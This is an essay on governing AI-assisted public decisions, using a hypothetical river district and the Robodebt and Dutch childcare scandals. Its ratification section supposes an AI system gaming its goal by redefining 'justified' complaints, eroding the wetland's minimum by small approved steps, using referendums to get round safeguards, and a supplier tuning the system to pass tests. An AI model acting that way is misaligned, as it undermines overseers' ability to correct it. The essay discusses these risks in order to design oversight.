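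The council would have to review the goal when 50 residents asked for it, when certain measurements crossed a limit, and every three years regardless. It should use only a few measurements, taken by people who don't depend on the system, such as an ecologist who counts nests. If each of five measurements has a 5 per cent chance of crossing its limit by accident in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23 per cent. With forty measurements it is 87 per cent, and the council would review the goal nearly every year.

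Dryzek and Pickering call full reflexivity "too much of a good thing", because a fully reflexive institution would spend all its time contemplating its own structure. Growers also need some stability, since they are unlikely to plant trees that take years to bear fruit if the definition of need may change every spring. But stable rules can help an institution reconsider its decisions. For example, an American law requires agencies to invite public comment on environmental impact statements. The district could similarly fix its review procedure for many years while leaving the goal open to revision.

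Anyone, including the system, could propose a new goal, but only the council could adopt it. The council would vote in public after the hydrologist had checked the likely effects, and the old goal would remain in force until then.

### A dispute over what counts as need

Suppose the drought is likely to last another year. In September the grower with drip irrigation files a complaint challenging the definition of need, and 50 residents sign it. The inspector finds no error in the grower's allocation, so the complaint goes to the council as a challenge to the goal.

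Orchards and livestock farms normally use 45 million cubic metres, and vegetables and other annual crops use 15 million. Under the past-use rule, they got 33 million and 11 million. The hydrologist estimates that 38 million, divided by need, would keep all the fruit trees and breeding animals alive. The farmers' association proposes defining need as the water that prevents a permanent loss. Farmers can replant onions the following spring, but an orchard takes years to replace.

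Wetland advocates accept the principle but want the district to apply it more widely. The wetland survives on 14 million, but its birds raise young only if it gets 15 million. The advocates argue that if farms receive water for this year's vegetables after the trees are safe, the wetland should receive water for this year's chicks. Some farmers answer that "need" refers to people's livelihoods and that a missed breeding season is not a need.

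The system works out what each definition would mean, in millions of cubic metres, with the city receiving 22 million in every case:

| Meaning of "need" | Orchards and livestock | Annual crops | Wetland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past use, with the wetland's minimum guaranteed | 33 | 11 | 14 |
| Water that prevents permanent loss, with the remainder for crops | 38 | 6 | 14 |
| The same, but with the birds' breeding season ahead of crops | 38 | 5 | 15 |

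In November an AI reflector interviews 400 residents and drafts a summary. Nearly all the residents agree that preventing permanent losses comes first, which takes 74 million of the 80 million. They disagree about the other 6 million, though the farmers and wetland advocates are arguing about only 1 million of it. The advocates read the draft and have one sentence changed because it called the birds an "amenity".

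Part of the remaining dispute is factual. The ecologist thinks the birds might manage on 14 million if 1 million of that arrived in April instead of August, and puts the chance of success at 60 per cent. Like the side job in the negotiation example, this option changes what the two sides are bargaining over. It may make it less urgent to decide whether a breeding season is a need, though it doesn't settle the question.

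In February the council votes six to three for the second definition and the April release, for one year only. It also pays vegetable growers from the fund for lost harvests. The growers record their dissent. They are losing 5 million cubic metres of water compared with the old rule, and many rent their land and have few savings. The advocates predict that the nests will fail. If the ecologist counts fewer than 30 nests in June, the council has to reconsider the extra million for the wetland.

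If the system had changed its own measure of need in September as a routine improvement, the orchards would have gained the same 5 million, and the vegetable growers would have found out about the change from their meters.

The process could still favour well-organised groups. *Reflexive governance* reports that established players tend to dominate attempts at reflexive government and that better-educated and wealthier citizens often dominate participation. An orchard owners' association can collect 50 signatures in an afternoon, while tenants who arrived in March may not know the rule exists. The hydrologist and the ecologist should therefore also be able to start a review on behalf of people who have not complained.

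### Whether separate ratification is enough

A system that can revise its own goals may revise the ones that keep it under control, even if it has no desire for power. Suppose a water district tells the system to reduce justified complaints. The system could do so without moving any water, by narrowing the definition of "justified". But if nobody can revise the goal, a rule that allocates water by past use might last for twenty years, with growers pumping more in every wet year to protect their future share.

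Separating proposal from ratification seems to avoid both dangers, because the system can point out a mistake and people decide what to do about it. This works well when the system openly changes its goal. If the published page defines need as preventing permanent loss and the system goes back to allocating by past use, it has broken a clear rule, and the hydrologist can show this from the allocations.

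It works less well against a series of small changes. Suppose the system proposes lowering the wetland's minimum by 2 per cent every year, always within the survey's margin of error. After ten approvals, the minimum has fallen from 14 million to 11.4 million, and the wetland is gone. The council should therefore compare each proposal with its original goal as well as with last year's.

A goal can also change without anyone proposing it. A new version of the model might count a farmer's loss of a tractor as "permanent loss", even though the published page is the same. Jonker and colleagues propose representing moral judgments by a set of past decisions that people found acceptable, which suggests one way to detect such a change. The district could keep 100 such cases, chosen at random, and run each new version on them before using it. If an update would change 2 per cent of all decisions,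 there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one of the 100 cases would come out differently. The council could then treat the update as a proposal to change the goal. It should keep some of the cases secret so that the supplier cannot tune the system to pass.

Whoever writes the proposals has some power over the result, as does whoever sets the order of votes on three water plans. If the council received forty proposals a year, it would also approve many of them unread. Limiting the system to two proposals a year would help, provided that residents could submit their own and someone other than the supplier checked the predicted effects.

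Ratification doesn't protect against a mistake that benefits the people who ratify. If five of the nine council members flood their own orchards, they can reject every alternative to past use. Automatic reviews can force them to vote but not to vote fairly. Residents could have a right to overrule the council in a referendum. Like any added way to correct mistakes, though, this could also become a way around a safeguard, since a persuasive system could use referendums to get its proposals adopted.

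The district can reduce this problem by making some changes easier than others. A simple majority could restore an earlier goal or narrow the system's powers, while a new goal would need two votes several months apart. The district should not allow the system to propose changes to its off switch, the independent gauges, the test cases or the ratification rule, though people could still amend these.

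All of this assumes that the system cannot act on a new goal before the council approves it, and that the council can judge what it is approving. A steel stop on the wetland's sluice guarantees the first condition for one part of the goal. The second may fail if the system is far more capable than the people checking it, because the council might approve a definition of need whose effects no hydrologist could work out. The council should reject such a definition, even if this means keeping a worse one for another year. Waiting is reasonable when the harm is reversible, but the thrifty grower's trees may die in the meantime. The council could give that orchard the missing 160,000 cubic metres as emergency relief while it looks for a definition it can understand.

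## Accountability for machine-assisted decisions

Even a council that understands the definition of need it adopts will sometimes be wrong, and some people will lose water as a result. They will want to know who made the decision, why, and whether anyone will face consequences. These questions are harder to answer when a machine is involved, because officials can blame the software and its supplier can blame the officials.

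### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, gives a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes it as a relationship between a person or organisation (the actor) and the body it answers to (the forum). The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

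Suppose the director of the river district's water office shuts off a farm's water by mistake. The director has to explain the order to the council and answer its questions. The council can then approve of the decision, or criticise it and dismiss the director. Consequences can also be informal or come from elsewhere. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anybody, but they can expose a failure so that parliament puts pressure on a minister. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, because otherwise the actor is just supplying information.

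Transparency is therefore not enough for accountability. The water office could publish every valve order and still be unaccountable if nobody had the job of examining the orders and the director could ignore questions about them.

Accountability also differs from causal responsibility. Lightning that destroys a river gauge may help cause a bad decision, but it has no conduct to justify. A minister may have to answer for a mistake by a clerk the minister never met.

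Legal liability is a duty under the law to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and it is separate from accountability. An insurer can compensate a farmer without anyone explaining what went wrong, and a council can dismiss a director for carelessness that broke no law.

### Whether a machine could answer for itself

A language model can explain a plan and answer a council's questions for as long as needed, but its explanation may not match the process that produced the plan. It is also hard to see what consequences the model could face. If the council switches it off, the district loses a tool and the supplier loses a customer, but nothing suggests that the model loses anything it values.

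The best argument for holding a machine accountable is an analogy with companies. A company has no feelings and cannot go to prison, yet courts fine companies and governments question them. The philosopher Christian List argued in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that AI systems resemble organised groups, since both can be agents without being human, and that both might in principle bear responsibility. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused.

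The comparison between machines and companies is weakest on the effect of penalties. A fine takes money from a company's owners, and managers who fear for their jobs then change how the company works. A machine would have only the money that people gave it. If a supplier put 1 million into its system's account and the system caused 5 million in damage, the victims would be 4 million short and the supplier would keep its other assets. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned in 2017 that legal personality for machines could shield people from liability in this way.

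If a future system cared about keeping its mandate and changed its conduct after criticism, it would meet more of Bovens's conditions. Questioning it would then be worthwhile, since one purpose of accountability is to help institutions learn. But the council would still have to justify choosing the machine, because the residents gave their authority to the council. Albania's Constitutional Court similarly held that using Diella could not transfer accountability away from officials.

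### Many hands

Finding the right person can be difficult even without a machine. Policies pass through committees and across many desks, and people often leave before anyone can see whether their ideas worked. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it:

- It can hold the organisation itself to account, which avoids having to identify anyone. A court can order the water office to pay, although the money may come from the residents it harmed.
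- It can hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below. This is simple, but the person may have known nothing about the mistake.
- It can hold any member responsible for the whole group. Bovens thinks this suits small bodies such as cabinets, but is unfair to a junior statistician in a large agency.
- It can judge each person by what that person did. Bovens considers this the fairest approach, but it takes the most evidence.

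Software increases the number of people who contribute to a decision, including those who supplied the data and contractors who may have left years ago. Bogiatzis-Gibbons points out in *Beyond Individual Accountability* (2024) that an AI system's decisions may also be at fault in aggregate, whereas appeals deal with them one at a time. Suppose a program wrongly flags 1 per cent of homeowners and 6 per cent of tenants for fraud. A tribunal can correct the case of one tenant who appeals, but it will not see the pattern unless someone counts all the cases.

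### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). We normally blame people for a result only if they had enough knowledge and control to prevent it. A machine that keeps learning after its release may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or prevent. If it causes harm, blaming either of them seems unfair, and blaming the machine makes little sense.

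Critics reply that most responsibility gaps are failures to assign duties. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. A dog's owner cannot predict everything it will do, but can keep it on a lead and pay for the damage if it bites. A council can likewise require someone to test its system, watch for odd results and stop it when they appear. If nobody has those duties, the council is at fault for not assigning them.

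This reply is convincing for accountability and compensation, because a council can decide in advance who must explain and who must pay. It works less well for blame. If everyone does their job properly and the system still fails in a way that no reasonable test would have caught, nobody deserves punishment. The same is true when an unprecedented flood destroys a sound bridge.

Accountability is harder to assign when people are given a duty that nobody can carry out, such as monitoring a system that no hydrologist can understand. Whoever approved the system under those conditions should then answer for it.

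### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the blame damages the human operator's reputation but not the technology's.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. American crash investigators found that the safety driver had failed to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers had contributed. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was partly to blame for looking at a phone, but Uber had assigned one person to spend hours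 watching a machine that usually worked.

A forum can guard against this by asking what the person could have done with the time, information and authority they had. Tests with planted errors, like those for the river district's reviewer, help answer that question.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, shows that a government can do serious harm using arithmetic. The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the overview by the royal commission that investigated the scheme.

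Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, usually for a much longer period. If the figures differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over that period.

Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income and so owing nothing. If the employer had given the whole year as the period of work, the system would spread the earnings evenly, at A$500 in each of 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The alleged debt would be A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the scheme's 10 per cent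 penalty.

Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand and asked employers for details. From September 2016 the system sent 20,000 notices a week. People had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to push people online. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

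Officials had known about the legal problem from the start. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 the responsible ministers received a document stating that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet weeks later stated that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

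Several forums could have stopped the scheme:

- The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but decided not to question publicly whether averaging was lawful. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was sound.
- A tribunal cancelled a number of debts because averaging could not prove them. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases and carried on with the rest. The decisions were unpublished, so other people could not easily use them.
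- In August 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that the method was not permissible. The department that had asked for the advice never had it finalised and did not act on it.

The government stopped raising debts by averaging alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled a further A$1.751 billion in debts. The ombudsman had relied heavily on information from the departments, so the checks failed together. Rost expects machine overseers to fail in the same way, though in this case people withheld the information.

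The consequences for the officials took years and were fairly light. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 people had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Two former department heads, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, accounted for 25 of the breaches. Both had already left the service and could not be punished, but they must disclose the findings if asked when seeking public service work in the next five years. The commission recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for four people still in the service, and one retired before the penalty could apply.

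In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced findings on six people. The commission found that Mark Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials who were preparing the cabinet submission in 2015, and that Serena Wilson had done so by intentionally misleading the ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four had not acted corruptly. The Point reports that one of them was Scott Morrison, the minister who approved the proposal's development and later became prime minister.

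The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. An inquiry that can compel people to answer questions may therefore explain a failure well but produce little evidence that a court can use.

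The state itself paid much more. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million that victims received in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so the new payment averages roughly A$3,800 each. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

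The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that agencies explain in plain language how their systems work. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms, and that a public body audit them. These measures would have helped, because an outside expert who saw the averaging rule could have found the flaw quickly, but they would have done less about officials who already knew of the flaw and hid it.

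### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Many had to return every euro they had received because of a small mistake on a form. Others had failed to pay the full parental share of the childcare costs. NL Times (2020) reports that the office treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion and stopped benefits without explaining why.

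Software helped choose whom to investigate. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that a self-learning program scored applications for risk, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials then examined the applications with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials received no information about why the program had given a high score.

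The program selected the families, but a harsh law and the tax office's interpretation of it made the consequences ruinous. One couple had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned, and fines raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000. Their two daughters went into care, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024).

One Dutch News article reports that the authorities removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, while the other gives 3,104. Neither figure shows how many of these children would have stayed at home without the debts.

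In 2017 one of the tax office's own legal advisers wrote that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. The national ombudsman also criticised the office's conduct that year. The highest administrative court continued to accept the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019.

A parliamentary committee reported in 2020 that the office had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. According to the Associated Press, the committee found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation. The report of a second inquiry, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), traces much of the misery to bad choices in how the state designed, introduced and carried out its laws. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reports that the inquiry blamed the government, parliament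 and the judiciary.

The whole Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. Bovens considers this kind of collective accountability suitable for cabinets, but its effect here was limited because Mark Rutte returned as prime minister a year later with the same four parties. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation, partly because the tax office, as an organ of the state, cannot be prosecuted under Dutch law. The data protection authority fined the office €2.75 million, which one part of the state paid to another.

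Neither scandal needed advanced AI. Robodebt divided one number by another, and the Dutch program only ranked applications. *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy*, a November 2026 opinion piece in The Point, argues that cruel and indifferent people chose Robodebt and that automation made it possible. That seems right, and it is a reason not to blame the machine in either case. The responsibility gap does not explain the scandals either, since investigators could establish much of what officials knew and did.

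### What current law covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign overseers who have the necessary training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, so the Act would cover a modern version of the Dutch program.

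These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products regulated by other EU rules, such as medical devices.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. In December 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. The rule may therefore still apply to an agency that has a clerk approve whatever the computer produces.

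The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. The convention requires states to ensure accountability and remedies for harm to human rights, and to protect democratic institutions and people's ability to form opinions freely. But it binds only states that ratify it, and lets them decide how to meet most of these duties.

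These rules largely do not cover a legislature's use of AI. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges interpret the law and systems meant to influence how people vote in elections or referendums, but not systems that draft bills or summarise public comments for members of parliament. The GDPR protects individuals whose data a system processes, not everyone to whom a statute applies. The convention comes closest, but a resident who thinks a faulty summary misled parliament could not use it to bring a complaint before an international court.

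National law often leaves an accountability gap too, because many constitutions protect members of parliament from legal action over how they vote. That leaves mainly voters to hold members to account, and voters may never learn that an AI system shaped the bill. A citizens' assembly is even less accountable, since its members never face re-election. The parliament that adopts an assembly's proposal should therefore have to justify it, and the organisers should answer for the software they chose.

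In one Tasmanian case, according to The Point, the state treasury questioned the job estimate for a planned luxury hotel, but other officials judged it "reasonable" after consulting Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. Their judgment supported the hotel's bid for special planning status. A rule like the GDPR's would not have applied because the decision was not about an individual.

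Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes that citizens be able to see which AI systems their government uses, for example in public registers like those of Helsinki and Amsterdam. An authority independent of the executive would supervise the use of these systems. The idea for this authority comes from the Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen, who wanted a separate branch of government to control the others. To cover legislatures too, the authority would also have to be independent of parliament, and parliament would need to record when it relied on AI.

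### A village without water

Suppose a village of 900 people in the river district uses 180 cubic metres of water a day. The supplier installs a new meter, but its software misreads the meter's units and records 1,800. The only pipe to the village can carry at most 600 a day, so the figure is impossible. The system attributes the reading to a burst main and recommends closing the valve.

At eleven on Friday night, the operator on duty has an hour to clear 30 alerts and approves the closure. The screen doesn't show the pipe's capacity or that the meter is new. A villager complains at nine the next morning. The reviewer looks up the same meter data, sees 1,800 and rejects the complaint. An engineer finally visits on Monday and reopens the valve at eleven in the morning, 60 hours after it was closed.

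Several people contributed to the village's 60 hours without water, though the operator would be the easiest to blame. If the reviewer had sent an engineer at once and the water had returned by noon on Saturday, the village would still have gone without for 13 hours. The failed review caused the other 47. The council had also allowed the office to cut off homes without a visit, and the director had left one person in charge of the night shift.

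The district could assign the duties like this before it uses the system:

| Who | Duty | Forum | Record | Remedy | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, as the legislature | Decide when the office may cut off homes | Voters, and a court that can review the rule | Public vote with reasons | Change the rule and fund compensation | Losing office, or a court striking down the rule |
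| Director, as agency head | Provide enough staff and a second source of data | The council | Staffing plans and test results | Restore the water and pay each household | Reprimand, loss of pay or dismissal |
| Operator | Check each closure with the information on the screen | The director, with appeal to an independent panel | A log of what the screen showed and for how long | Reopen the valve when someone reports a fault | Retraining or discipline for avoidable lapses |
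| Supplier | Set up the meter correctly and block impossible readings | The district under the contract, then a civil court | Settings and test results, with copies held by the district | Fix every meter of that type and repay the district's costs | Damages or loss of the contract |
| Reviewer | Check complaints about lost water within hours, using independent evidence | An ombudsman | Each complaint, the evidence used and the reasons | Reverse the decision and reopen similar cases | Public criticism or removal from the post |

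The villagers shouldn't have to wait while these people argue over their shares of the blame. The district should pay every household within a week and then recover what it can from the supplier. The AI Act would offer limited help even if the district were in the EU. Its right to an explanation does not cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk because they manage critical infrastructure such as the water supply.

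The operator should probably face no penalty, because with two minutes and an incomplete screen they had little chance of spotting the error. That would change if the screen had shown the pipe's capacity and the operator had dismissed the warning without reading it. The reviewer had more time and could have phoned the village or looked up the pipe's capacity, so the ombudsman should expect a better explanation from the reviewer. The supplier is most clearly at fault, since a single line of code could have rejected any reading above 600.

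The district also needs rules for people who leave. If the director resigns before the council's hearing, the council should still be able to require evidence, publish its findings and recover part of any severance payment. The office should keep the logs for several years and store a copy where neither the director nor the supplier can delete it.

If instead everyone had done these things properly and the meter had failed in a way no test would have caught, nobody would deserve a sanction. The director would still have to explain the failure to the council, the district would still owe the households money, and the council would have to justify to the village any decision to let the system keep recommending that homes lose their water.
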